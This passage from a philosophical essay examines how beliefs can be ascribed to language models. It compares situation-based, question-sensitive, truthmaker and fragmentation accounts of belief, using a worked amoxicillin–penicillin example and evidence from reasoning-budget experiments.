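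Saying that a model believes φ within k if it reliably affirms φ at some budget up to k would keep the set of beliefs from shrinking as k increases, but it would also credit the model with believing q at 4,000 tokens because it would have affirmed q if stopped at 200. The model may have no way to tell that 200 was the right place to stop. This is the same mistake as crediting an agent with whichever of the two trivial programs happens to be right.

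Experiments on how reasoning budgets affect correctness show both gains and losses, although they do not measure belief by this definition. In *BeyondBench* (2025), which tests models on algorithmic problems, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the easier tasks rose from 52% with minimal reasoning to 96% with a high budget. GPT-5 and o3 scored about 97% at every budget, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly, from 90% to 88%. Averages can hide gains and losses on individual questions, which *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tracks as the budget rises. More reasoning helped far more often than it hurt, but models got some questions right at one budget and wrong at a larger one.

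Some of these apparent losses occur because a model runs out of tokens before it finishes. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* still found losses after excluding unfinished answers, and 86% to 94% of the affected questions showed a loss in only one model. This suggests that a loss depends more on the model than on the question.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) identifies another source of misleading losses. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell among the chains of reasoning that were still running, mostly because the chains that had already finished were disproportionately correct. In the small models tested, only about 3% of chains reached a correct answer early and ended with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found chains that moved from a correct answer to a wrong one, so real losses do happen, but a falling accuracy curve can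 greatly exaggerate them.

A larger budget can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had reached most of its correct answers by about 10,000 tokens, but its average certainty kept rising after that.

### Did the model already believe it?

Suppose a model reliably affirms q only after 200 tokens of reasoning. Halpern and colleagues' logic allows us to say either that it believed q all along or that it came to believe q. The logic treats the agent's algorithm as finishing within one round, and whoever applies the logic decides how long a round is. If all the reasoning fits in one round, the agent knows q as soon as someone asks. If the reasoning is spread over several rounds, each step changes the agent's local data, and the agent knows q only at the end.

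Behaviour at smaller budgets can help us decide whether a model believed q before it started reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how a model's predicted answer changes as it generates reasoning. If a model affirms q reliably at budget 0 and its answer never changes, there is a good case that it believed q from the start. If it affirms q only 60% of the time at budget 0, it is more natural to say that it had the premises and a reliable way of combining them.

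Similarly, most people who have never counted the letters in "amoxicillin" could work out that there are more than nine, but if they did, we would say that they had found this out, not that they had believed it all along. We would be less sure if the answer took them no noticeable effort. There may be no exact point where finding out begins, and stating the budget means we don't have to choose one. We can also choose the budget to suit the ascription's use. For a chatbot that must answer a patient immediately, belief within a budget of 0 matters most.

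### Knowledge in the cross-entropy game papers

In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025), Hongler and Emil propose text games scored with a language model's probabilities. They first distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A model's explicit knowledge consists of the questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability when sampled. If most of its answers say that an ant has six legs, this fact is part of its explicit knowledge. Its implicit knowledge consists of the answers an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text.

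This original definition sets no limit on computation, so implicit knowledge can be enormous. If a model can recognise legal chess moves, Hongler and Emil count perfect play as part of its implicit knowledge, because an algorithm could in principle search every possible game. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed computation budget to both definitions, so perfect play no longer counts as implicit knowledge under any realistic budget.

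One of their methods tests a statement s by comparing its probability in two contexts:

Δ(s) = log P(s after "The following statement is true:") − log P(s after "The following statement is false:")

If Δ is positive, the algorithm classifies s as true. Suppose the logarithms for q are −20 and −23. Then Δ is 3, so the model assigns q about 20 times as much probability after the first introduction as after the second. The algorithm classifies q as true even if the model usually hedges when a user asks about it. Because the same sentence appears in both contexts, the comparison largely cancels out the effect of how common its wording is. Hongler and colleagues suggest averaging over paraphrases to reduce the effect of the exact prompt.

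Explicit knowledge is part of implicit knowledge, because sampling is itself an algorithm that uses the probabilities. Implicit knowledge also includes, for example, the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which a program can read directly but the model generally cannot state. Recovering that probability by sampling is impractical, because a ten-token sentence whose tokens each have probability 0.1 will turn up about once in ten billion samples.

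"Explicit" and "implicit" mean something different here than in logics of belief. Explicit knowledge here has to be correct, so it excludes false stated beliefs. Implicit knowledge in the 2026 sense need not be closed under entailment, because computing a consequence may exceed the budget. Hongler and Emil say that written reasoning could count as explicit, because the model produces the answer, or as implicit, because a procedure extracts the answer from the model.

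The implicit definition is too broad for ascribing beliefs, because a program that can read a model's probabilities may also ignore them. If the program can test whether 391 is prime by dividing it by smaller numbers, the answer counts as implicit knowledge of every language model, including one that cannot do arithmetic. A program could also find that Δ is positive for p and for p → q, and then infer q itself. The model would get credit for the program's inference. Algorithmic knowledge avoids this by requiring the algorithm to belong to the agent.

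### Answers or beliefs?

The main objection is that this approach describes what a system answers, not what it believes. A program that returns "Yes" to every sentence with an even number of letters would count as explicitly knowing all those sentences, but nobody would say it believed them. A chatbot told to play a salesman who denies that a drug has side effects would seem to believe that the drug has none. And if believing q is just being disposed to say "yes" to q, a model's belief cannot explain why it says "yes".

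Halpern and colleagues would reply that the procedure matters because agents act on its results. They describe an agent that keeps sending a message to a second agent until it receives an acknowledgement. Before the acknowledgement arrives, a third agent might tell it something that could be true only if the message had got through. The first agent then implicitly knows that the second has the message, but it keeps sending because its program checks only for the acknowledgement. The result of that check predicts what the agent will do, which is much of what we want from a belief ascription. The even-letter program is different, because nothing acts on its answers.

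This reply works well for programs in which one test controls both what they say and what they do. A language model has no such test that we know of, and its answers and actions come from separate runs of the same network in different contexts. The model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false law of gravity, for example, relied on the law in one task and denied it in another. The reply therefore depends on evidence that a model's answers fit its actions. Yamin and colleagues checked for this kind of fit when they compared stated probabilities with medical decisions. The salesman chatbot would fail such a check if, in a separate task, it chose a different drug for a patient because of the side effects it had denied.

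## Belief states built from situations, questions and topics

If a belief is whatever answer a procedure gives, almost any list of answers can count as a list of beliefs. Hintikka's theory has the opposite fault, because a single set of possible worlds settles everything the agent believes, including q. Several philosophers and logicians have tried to find a middle way by keeping a single belief state that determines all of an agent's beliefs, but building it from something other than plain possible worlds.

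### Situations instead of worlds

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, replaces worlds with situations. A situation can make a sentence true, make it false, leave it undecided, or make it both true and false. It treats longer sentences as follows:

- Not-φ is true when φ is false, and false when φ is true.
- "φ and ψ" is true when both parts are true, and false when at least one is false.
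- "φ or ψ" is true when at least one part is true, and false when both are false.
- φ → ψ is short for "not-φ or ψ", so it is true when φ is false or ψ is true.

The agent has one set of situations and explicitly believes φ if and only if φ is true in every situation in that set. Lorini quotes Levesque's informal description of an explicitly believed sentence as one "actively held to be true by an agent".

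| Situation | p | q | Is p → q true? | Is q true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | yes | yes |
| b | true | undecided | no | no |
| c | both true and false | undecided | yes | no |

Suppose the agent's set contains a and c. Then p and p → q are true in both situations, but q is true only in a, so the agent believes p and p → q without believing q. It doesn't believe not-p, because p is not false in a.

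Undecided sentences alone cannot produce this result, as situation b shows. If p is true and not also false, p → q can be true only if q is true. The failure therefore requires a situation in which amoxicillin both is and is not a penicillin. It is strange to attribute such a situation to a model's belief state merely because the model hedged about an allergy.

Explicit beliefs are still closed under a weaker relation called tautological entailment. One sentence tautologically entails another if every situation that makes the first true also makes the second true. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* traces Levesque's approach to earlier work on this relation and contrasts it with syntactic approaches such as awareness logic, which single out particular sentences.

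Under this relation, an agent believes a conjunction exactly when it believes both parts, and an agent that believes p also believes "p or r" for any r. It need not believe every tautology, because a situation can leave "amoxicillin is a penicillin or it is not" undecided. An agent that believes p and p → q must believe "q, or amoxicillin both is and is not a penicillin". Most people would dismiss the second half of that sentence and conclude q, but Levesque's agent may be unable to, because its belief state can include situations where the second half is true.

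Levesque's logic also lets an agent believe p and p → q while denying q. In a situation where p is both true and false and q is false, the sentences p, p → q and not-q are all true. An agent whose belief state contains only that situation believes all three without believing everything. However, an agent that believes p and not-q also believes "p and not-q", which is equivalent to the negation of p → q. So if a model affirms p, p → q and not-q, the logic predicts that it will also affirm "amoxicillin is a penicillin, but people allergic to penicillin need not avoid it". A tester could check this prediction with one more question.

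### Beliefs as answers to questions

*Questions in Action* (Hoek, 2022) describes a traveller named Tom who meets a sphinx. She asks him for an English word that ends in -MT, and he cannot think of one. That night he writes home that he never dreamt sphinxes were real, and spells "dreamt" correctly. It seems wrong to say that he lacked the information about the word's spelling, but if he had it, we need to explain why he couldn't use it to answer the sphinx.

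Hoek's explanation is that Tom had an answer to one question but not to another. He represents a question as a partition of the possible worlds into cells, with each world in exactly one cell. Each cell is a complete answer. A belief consists of a question and the cells the agent leaves open, and it is true if the actual world is in one of those cells.

The question "How is 'dreamt' spelled?" groups possible worlds by the spelling of that word, while "Which English words end in -MT?" groups them by the full list of such words. The sentence "'Dreamt' ends in -MT" partly answers both questions. Believing it as an answer to the first question is different from believing it as an answer to the second, even though it is true in the same worlds either way. Tom believes it only as an answer to the question about spelling.

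This approach fits the reversal failure well. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may be able to answer "Who is Daphne Barrington?" but not "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Hintikka's theory cannot distinguish knowing one answer from knowing the other, because both answers are true in the same worlds.

The philosopher Seth Yalcin had already developed a question-sensitive account of belief. Stalnaker had considered the idea in 1991 and dismissed it because he thought it might explain how people answer questions but not how they act in general. He wanted an account that covered more than "expert systems and people who staff information booths", as Hoek quotes him. Hoek therefore connects questions to choices. A choice raises a question if a complete answer would settle how well each option would turn out. Writing the letter raises the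 spelling question, and facing the sphinx raises the question about -MT. A belief disposes the agent to act on it whenever a choice raises the question that the belief answers.

### Links between questions

On this picture, questions can contain other questions. "What date is it?" contains "What month is it?", because any complete answer to the first also answers the second. A choice that depends only on the month also raises the question about the date, since knowing the date would be enough to choose well. An agent with a view on the date will therefore use it when only the month matters. Hoek therefore holds that agents believe every part of what they believe, though not everything that follows from it. Their beliefs form a "web of questions", in which views on different questions are connected through the questions that those questions both contain.

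Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, gives another reason to distinguish between equivalent contents. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped surely believes that tigers are. But someone who believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each need not believe that it holds 156 eggs. A theory that accepts the first claim and also closes belief under logical equivalence cannot accept the second:

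1. Suppose φ entails ψ. Then φ is equivalent to "φ and ψ".
2. By closure under equivalence, an agent that believes φ also believes "φ and ψ".
3. An agent that believes a conjunction believes each part, so it believes ψ.

Replacing worlds with sentences avoids this result, but it does not settle which inferences should be automatic. Hoek points out that someone who believes "it's 8:30 pm" seems to believe "it's evening" automatically, although nothing in the grammar of the sentences connects them. The connection is easy to state in terms of questions, because an answer to "What time is it exactly?" also answers "What part of the day is it?"

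### Which question does the conditional answer?

Whether Hoek's account permits the amoxicillin failure depends on the question that p → q answers. The worlds are numbered as before, with p and q both true in world 1, only p true in world 2, only q true in world 3, and neither true in world 4.

| Question | Cells |
|---|---|
| Is amoxicillin a penicillin? | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| Should people allergic to penicillin avoid amoxicillin? | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
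| Is p → q true? | {1, 3, 4}, {2} |
| The first two questions together | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

Suppose p → q answers the yes-or-no question in the third row. None of the first three questions contains another, so the agent can answer "yes" to whether p and whether p → q while having no view on whether q, or even while answering "no" to it.

But Hoek's own definitions point to the joint question in the last row. On his account, a conjunction answers the combination of the questions that its parts answer, and a negation answers the same question as the sentence it negates. Since logicians treat p → q as "not both p and not-q", it answers the joint question about p and q. In that case, an agent that believes both p and p → q acts as if it believed q. We can show this by adapting an argument Hoek uses about the classical theory of belief.

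Suppose a model with both beliefs would prescribe amoxicillin to an allergic patient. If q is false, prescribing is worth 10 and avoiding the drug is worth 0. If q is true, these values are swapped. After the model decides to prescribe, we offer it a bet that pays 1 if p is true and loses 30 if p is false. The model accepts because the bet depends only on whether p is true, and it believes p.

| World | Prescribe and accept the bet | Avoid the drug and decline the bet |
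|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | −30 | 10 |
| 4 | −20 | 0 |

The model's belief in p → q rules out world 2, and in every other world, prescribing and accepting the bet is the worse combination. The combined choice raises the joint question, which this belief answers, so the belief should stop the model from ending up with that combination. The model can act on both beliefs only by not prescribing, which means it must behave as if q were true.

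So the account either places almost no restriction on the three answers or rules out the failure altogether. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024) object in *Idle Questions* that Hoek's theory has omniscience problems very similar to those it was meant to solve, and the joint reading supports that objection. They also object that Hoek ties belief to action too rigidly, which is relevant to sampling. A model that affirms q in 60 of 100 conversations faces the same question every time but acts on an affirmative answer only some of the time. Hoek resists the idea that beliefs influence action only occasionally, because such beliefs would be useless for explaining behaviour. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they are healthy, her belief explains the habit only if its influence is steady. A language model's variable answers cast doubt on this assumption. Kipper and colleagues sketch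 a more general version of the theory that would meet both objections.

### Consequences that change the topic

Suppose you believe that you locked your front door. It follows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, yet you may not believe that, and a report that the door is open might make you reconsider. The philosopher Stephen Yablo attributes this to a change in subject matter, since the consequence is about evidence as well as the door. Similarly, a model may affirm that amoxicillin is a penicillin but not that any leaflet denying this is wrong. The second claim follows from the first but introduces a new topic, leaflets.

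Francesco Berto has developed topic-sensitive accounts that keep possible worlds. In a simple version, an agent believes φ if and only if φ is true at every world the agent leaves open and the topic of φ is part of the topic of the agent's belief state. The topic of a sentence combines the topics of its atomic sentences. This version explains the missing belief about leaflets but not the amoxicillin case. If an agent believes p → q, the topic of its belief state already includes the topic of q, so the topic condition cannot rule out belief in q. Restricting awareness to a vocabulary has the same limitation.

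*Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (Jago 2024) builds the belief state from smaller pieces. Truthmaker semantics explains a sentence's meaning by the states that would make it true, such as the state of amoxicillin being a penicillin. States can combine into larger states, including impossible ones. An exact truthmaker must be wholly relevant to the sentence, so a truthmaker for "φ and ψ" combines one for φ with one for ψ, while a truthmaker for either φ or ψ is enough for "φ or ψ".

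An agent's belief state is a set of such states, and the agent believes φ if and only if two conditions hold:

- Every state that makes φ true is part of some state in the agent's belief state.
- Every state in the agent's belief state has a part that makes φ true.

The first condition rules out new subject matter, and the second requires the agent's information to support φ. Let P be the state of amoxicillin being a penicillin, and suppose P is the only state in the model's belief state. Let r again be "amoxicillin was first sold in the 1970s", and let R be the state that makes it true. P makes "p or r" true, so the second condition holds. But R also makes "p or r" true, and R is not part of P, so the first condition fails. The model therefore believes p but not "p or r", although p entails "p or r". Levesque's logic cannot give this result, because in it an agent that believes p always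 believes "p or r" too.

By contrast, believing p and p → q does not amount to believing q. Let N be the state of amoxicillin not being a penicillin, and let Q be the state that makes q true. Because p → q means "not-p or q", N and Q each make it true. The belief state contains P combined with Q, P combined with N, and all three combined. The first condition for believing q holds, because Q is part of P combined with Q. The second fails, because P combined with N has no part that makes q true.

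So the agent fails to believe q because, as in Levesque's logic, we include an impossible state in which amoxicillin both is and is not a penicillin. The failure does not come from a new topic. If we removed the impossible states, only P combined with Q would remain, and the agent would believe q.

Jago checks eight closure principles from the literature. His account keeps only one in its full classical form, that an agent believes "φ and ψ" if and only if it believes both φ and ψ. He also discusses an objection to theories that limit belief by concepts or topics. You don't need to know what a babirusa is to believe that either babirusas are mammals or they are not. A model would presumably affirm a similar sentence about a drug it had never encountered. But if your belief about babirusas put them into your belief state, the topic restriction would no longer keep out other claims about them.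 Jago replies that different states of affairs can account for your having different beliefs, so the beliefs need not merge into one body. The reply works, but it weakens the idea that we can identify all of an agent's beliefs from a single belief state.

Jago acknowledges that his account does not represent limited resources. A chess player who makes a bad move may have all the relevant concepts and be thinking about the right topic, but still fail to work out the better move. Jago also doubts that anyone clearly believes the premises of a trivial inference without believing its conclusion. He treats apparent examples as borderline cases, in which it is indeterminate whether the agent believes the conclusion. That seems a fair description of a model that affirms q 60% of the time. It is less convincing for the two-hop experiments, in which the inference was short but accuracy without written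 reasoning was no better than chance.

### The fit with prompting

Question-sensitive accounts seem well suited to language models because a prompt usually poses a question. A chatbot also resembles Stalnaker's information booth, so his original worry matters less for chatbots than for people. In the two-hop experiments, "Who is Russ's spouse?", "Where was Hay born?" and "Where was Russ's spouse born?" are different questions, and a model may have answers only to the first two.

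The approach also offers a way to describe written reasoning. Hoek treats deduction as asking questions that bring separate answers together. An agent may fail because it lacks the concepts for a new question, because the question is too big to handle, or because it does not see which question to ask. Size can quickly become a problem, since combining ten independent yes-or-no questions gives 1,024 cells. A model that writes down that Russ's spouse is Hay has found a useful intermediate question. This describes what the model needs, but we still need evidence about how it computes to explain why it can't answer the final question directly.

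A model can affirm, deny or withhold judgment on each of p, p → q and q, which gives 27 patterns. We can compare the accounts by counting how many of these patterns each one allows. The counts leave out cases where a model affirms both a sentence and its negation.

| Account | Patterns allowed, out of 27 | Affirms p and p → q, withholds q | Affirms p and p → q, denies q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque | 12 | yes | only if it also denies p → q |
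| Hoek, with p → q answering a yes-or-no question | 27 | yes | yes |
| Hoek, with p → q answering the joint question | 16 | no | no |
| Berto, simple version | 12 | no | no |
| Jago | 16 | yes | only if it also denies p → q |

On both Levesque's and Jago's theories, an agent that believes two sentences also believes their conjunction. A 90% acceptance rule can violate this requirement even when a model's probabilities are coherent. With the earlier counts of 92, 92 and 84, the rule accepts p and p → q but rejects their conjunction, which is true only where p and q are both true and so has a probability of 0.84. Neither theory can describe these stated beliefs unless we use a different acceptance rule.

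Rewording is harder for these accounts to handle. "People allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin" and "amoxicillin is a drug that people allergic to penicillin should avoid" are true in the same worlds, concern the same topic and have the same truthmakers. As yes-or-no questions, they also divide the worlds in the same way. None of these accounts allows a model to believe one but not the other. Lorini's belief bases do, because in them the agent believes the sentence itself.

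A defender of the question-sensitive view could reply that the two wordings raise different questions. Hoek notes that emphasis can change which question a sentence raises. "Tom knows that *dreamt* ends in -MT" suggests that he could name the word, whereas "Tom knows that dreamt ends in *-MT*" suggests only that he can spell it. Similarly, the second wording about amoxicillin might suggest the question of which drugs to avoid. This is a good explanation when the tester asks an open question, but it doesn't work for yes-or-no prompts. "Yes" is the right answer to both prompts in exactly the same worlds, so on Hoek's definition, choosing between "yes" and "no" raises the same question in both cases. If the defender posited a new question every time the answers differed, no evidence could count against the theory.

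Jago offers a more general reply, with an example in which Anna describes her eye problems to Cath, whom she thinks of as the hospital's expert on eyes. Anna doesn't know the word "ophthalmologist", but we can still say that she believes Cath is an ophthalmologist, because she can tell ophthalmologists from other people. On this view, a model that rejects one wording of a belief may still have the belief and merely fail to recognise the sentence that expresses it.

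That is plausible if one wording uses an unfamiliar technical term, such as "contraindicated". It is less plausible for the two amoxicillin sentences, which use almost the same ordinary words. The reply also means that affirmation is not a reliable test of belief. If a model affirms one wording in 48 of 50 samples and the other in 12 of 50, the tester needs other evidence about whether it believes q. The tester could give the model patient records and see what it prescribes. If it avoids amoxicillin for allergic patients however the records describe the allergy, Jago's reply looks right. If its prescriptions also change with the wording, there is little evidence that it has one belief behind both sentences.

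## Several belief states in one system, or several believers

Levesque's and Jago's accounts give an agent a single belief state. They allow a model to affirm p and p → q while denying q, but only if it also denies p → q. Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning removes that condition by giving one agent several belief states, which they call frames of mind.

### The logic of local reasoning

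In this logic, Fagin and Halpern assign each agent a family of sets of possible worlds. The family has at least one member, and no member is empty. The clause for belief is the same as in the loose neighbourhood semantics:

Bφ is true if and only if φ is true at every world in at least one of the agent's sets.

As before, p and q are both true in world 1, only p is true in world 2, only q in world 3, and neither in world 4.

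| Frame of mind | Worlds in the set | What is true throughout it |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 1, 2 | p |
| T₂ | 1, 3, 4 | p → q |
| T₃ | 2, 4 | not-q |

An agent with these three frames believes p, p → q and not-q. It doesn't believe "p and not-q", the negation of p → q, because that sentence is true only at world 2 and no frame consists of world 2 alone.

Consequences of a single belief are another matter.

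1. Suppose the agent believes φ, and φ entails ψ.
2. Then φ is true at every world in some set T in the family.
3. Since ψ is true wherever φ is, ψ is also true at every world in T.
4. So the agent believes ψ.

If φ and ψ are equivalent, the argument applies in both directions, so the agent believes both or neither. It also believes every tautology. It can believe p in one frame and not-p in another, but it can't believe the single sentence "p and not-p", because that would require an empty frame.

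In this logic, a set Γ of non-modal sentences is exactly the set of some agent's non-modal beliefs if and only if it contains every tautology, no contradiction, and everything that any one of its members entails. We have just seen that every agent's beliefs meet these conditions. Conversely, given such a Γ, let the agent have one frame for each sentence in Γ, consisting of all the worlds where that sentence is true. The agent then believes everything in Γ. It has no other non-modal beliefs, because any non-modal sentence true throughout one of those frames is entailed by a member of Γ and is therefore in Γ.

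A model can affirm, deny or withhold judgment on each of p, p → q and q, which gives 27 possible patterns. The logic of local reasoning allows 14 of them, including those in which the model affirms both premises but withholds judgment on q or denies it. Unrestricted awareness allows 21 patterns, but not the one in which the model affirms both premises and denies q. Local reasoning therefore covers more of the observed failures, and it excludes more of the other patterns, such as affirming q but not p → q. Some of its exclusions depend on the logician's reading of "if", on which anyone who denies p → q must affirm p.

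The logic also fits beliefs that come from a probability threshold. Suppose an agent has coherent probabilities and believes every sentence to which it assigns a probability of at least 90%. If its frames are all the sets of worlds whose total probability is at least 0.9, then the logic assigns it exactly those beliefs, including the eleven jointly inconsistent sentences about the ten-ticket lottery. A list of stated beliefs therefore can't show whether a model has many belief states or one graded state.

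Fagin and Halpern define implicit belief here by pooling the frames, so that the agent implicitly believes whatever is true at every world that all its frames share. T₁ and T₂ share only world 1, so an agent with only those two frames implicitly believes q. Adding T₃ leaves no shared world, so the agent implicitly believes everything. Pooling therefore identifies the missing consequence for a model that withholds q, but not for one that denies it.

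Rewording failures and arithmetic mistakes remain impossible on this view. "60 plus 12 is 74" is false in every possible world, so no frame can support it. A defender could say that someone who affirms it has misunderstood the sentence rather than believed something impossible. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* accepts this kind of explanation for some cases. A person walking around in a T-shirt may say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" because they are unsure about the scale, not the weather. But this doesn't explain a chess player who overlooks a checkmate two moves away despite knowing every fact needed to see it coming. A model that uses "74" correctly everywhere else seems more like the chess player.

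### When each belief state is active

Local reasoning gives an agent several belief states but includes no account of when the agent uses each one. Philosophers who call belief fragmented try to provide one. A fragment is one of an agent's several belief states, active under some conditions and not others.

The standard example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who reported in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes how such a person might behave. He points north as if the street ran east–west when he is on the street, and as if the tracks ran north–south when he is on the train. Wherever he is, he treats the two as parallel.

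Lewis follows one consistent map of Princeton in some circumstances and a different consistent map in others. Egan considers whether a single inconsistent belief state would be enough to describe him, but Lewis doesn't behave like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. The same objection applies to awareness logic without axiom D, because we can't tell from its list of explicit beliefs which of them will guide the model when it writes a prescription.

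In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent an agent by an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a type of choice the agent might face, with the information available to the agent in that condition. Their example is Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H but, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H. They compare him to a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number. This closely matches the reversal failure, since the models in those experiments could go from a name to a description but not back.

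Egan describes a related case in which Lucille can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. A model that can't complete "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" might likewise recognise Daphne Barrington's name in a yes-or-no question. An access table can list recall and recognition in separate rows.

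For the amoxicillin example, with each prompt as a condition, the table could look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Worlds left open | Relevant information available |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether amoxicillin is a penicillin | 1, 2 | p |
| Asked whether, if it is a penicillin, people allergic to penicillin should avoid it | 1, 3, 4 | p → q |
| Asked whether people allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

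For a model that denies q, the last row would contain only worlds 2 and 4. Every row is closed under entailment, so the failure appears only when we compare rows. If we count two wordings of q as different conditions, the table can also represent a rewording failure.

Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb is that we should ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with having it. They reject the simpler rule that an agent believes whatever is available in at least one row, because they think the relation between access and belief is too messy for a simple rule. The simpler rule would bring back Fagin and Halpern's clause. Stalnaker relied on a principle like this for belief, and Lewis tentatively accepted one for knowledge. It implies that a model that affirms only one wording of q believes q outright, whereas on Elga and Rayo's view the verdict depends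 on what else the model does.

A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021), explains why one might want several rows even for an agent whose beliefs don't conflict. Elga and Rayo consider an agent with a single set of credences that may be incoherent, but not in obvious ways. Whenever A obviously entails B, the agent must give B at least as much credence as A. Many proofs reach a surprising conclusion by obvious steps. Since credence can't fall at any step, the agent must give the conclusion at least as much credence as the starting point, and so can't miss the surprising consequence.

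If there are several rows, an obvious consequence need only become available as the agent's attention moves from one condition to the next. Written reasoning seems to work this way. When a model writes "amoxicillin is a penicillin", it changes the condition under which it answers the question about q.

### Does a fragment explain anything?

The amoxicillin table has one row for each of the three prompts. It would have reproduced the answers whatever they were, and it doesn't predict the answer to a fourth prompt.

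Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragmentation in general does not help explain behaviour. Its defenders might propose a law that if you believe p, you will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But Norby argues that the only available account of "active" is that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding your behaviour. The law then amounts to saying that you act as if p is true when you act as if p is true. We could replace "active" with conditions that psychologists have discovered, such as how recently you last recalled something, but Norby thinks those conditions would then explain the behaviour without the fragments.

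Norby also doesn't expect fragments to match any known division of memory. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that any creature with eight legs is an arachnid. One memory system may store all of this person's beliefs about animals, yet a picture of an octopus brings only some of these beliefs to mind. The boundary between fragments would then have to fall within a single memory system.

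Norby's remaining objection is to the weaker claim that someone who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances. People who merely go along with p do this too. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may talk as if the tooth is gold to keep the conversation moving, even though you know it isn't. A theory of belief that can't distinguish going along with p from believing it leaves out something important.

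Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very specific conditions would be a mere list of dispositions. They require conditions narrow enough to capture most of what the agent rationally does, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Egan adds that some possible pattern of behaviour should count against interpreting an agent as acting on beliefs at all.

We can put numbers on the difference between narrow and broad conditions. Suppose a tester asks about p, p → q and q in four settings: an exam, a patient leaflet, a pharmacist's notes and casual chat. The model can affirm, deny or withhold in each of the 12 cases, which gives 531,441 possible patterns of answers. A table with one row per question in each setting fits all of them. Now suppose the table has only two rows, each covering one or more whole settings, and the answers in each row must be consistent and closed under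 entailment. That table fits at most 640 patterns, even if the tester groups the settings after seeing the answers, so it would be a discovery if a model's answers matched one of them.

But each row of the smaller table is closed, so the table can't represent a model that affirms p and p → q but withholds q in the same setting. To represent that model, the rows have to correspond to types of question instead. One row might cover questions about what a drug is and include p, while the other covers advice to patients and includes p → q but not p. This table predicts that the model will also hesitate over new advice that depends on p, such as whether the packaging needs a penicillin warning, and that it will affirm q once the user tells it that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

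This also partly answers Norby's claim that fragments add nothing to an explanation. Listing the conditions for each belief separately would not show that a group of beliefs becomes available together. If there is such a group, one answer from it is evidence about the others.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, go further and treat fragments as real storage structures. On their theory, a contradiction within a fragment triggers revision, but a contradiction between fragments need not. The mind normally updates one fragment at a time and can store copies of the same belief in several. They support this with conditioning experiments in which a dog learns in one place that a bell means food, then unlearns it in a second place by hearing the bell without getting fed. Back in the first place, the dog salivates at the bell again. They attribute this to the second place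 activating a different fragment, which left the original association intact.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by training Slocum and colleagues' model out of using its false law of gravity in exam problems, then checking whether the law still appears in code for simulating orbits. It is also easier with a language model than with a person to investigate whether fragments match anything inside the system. Coda-Forno and colleagues, for instance, found signs that models store a fact and its reversal as separate entries.

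Some failures may have a cause other than separate storage. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access to information, based on how agents process their representations. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two databases that a mind can open only one at a time and a single database of which it can reach only half. They admit they have no idea how to tell poorly organised information from a poor search.

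Schwarz considers fragmentation promising but crude. People can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, whereas under fragmentation they should be able to combine any number of facts from the same fragment but no facts from different fragments. The decline that Pandey and colleagues measured in longer mathematical solutions was gradual, so it is hard to attribute to a boundary between fragments. Fragmentation seems better suited to the gravity case, where the model's answers changed with the task.

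### Model, conversation or persona

Norby's example of going along with a falsehood is like the case of the chatbot that plays a salesman and denies a drug's side effects. We might call the denial pretence, a fragment of the chatbot's beliefs, or the salesman's belief and not the chatbot's. Egan raises the last possibility for people. If one agent controlled a body during the day and another at night, it would be wrong to describe them as one agent with fragmented beliefs, but it's hard to say where the boundary lies between one fragmented agent and two agents.

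For language models, the question of whether there is one believer or several arises even without role-play, because one trained network takes part in a huge number of conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for the bearer of a belief, the thing to which we ascribe it, and draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025).

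| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's design and learned weights | It behaves very differently in different contexts and doesn't change during a conversation |
| Physical instance | A particular piece of hardware running the model | One conversation may move between data centres, and one chip may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | The system may switch models partway through |
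| Thread | A series of virtual instances that pass one conversation along | It may be spread over several different models |

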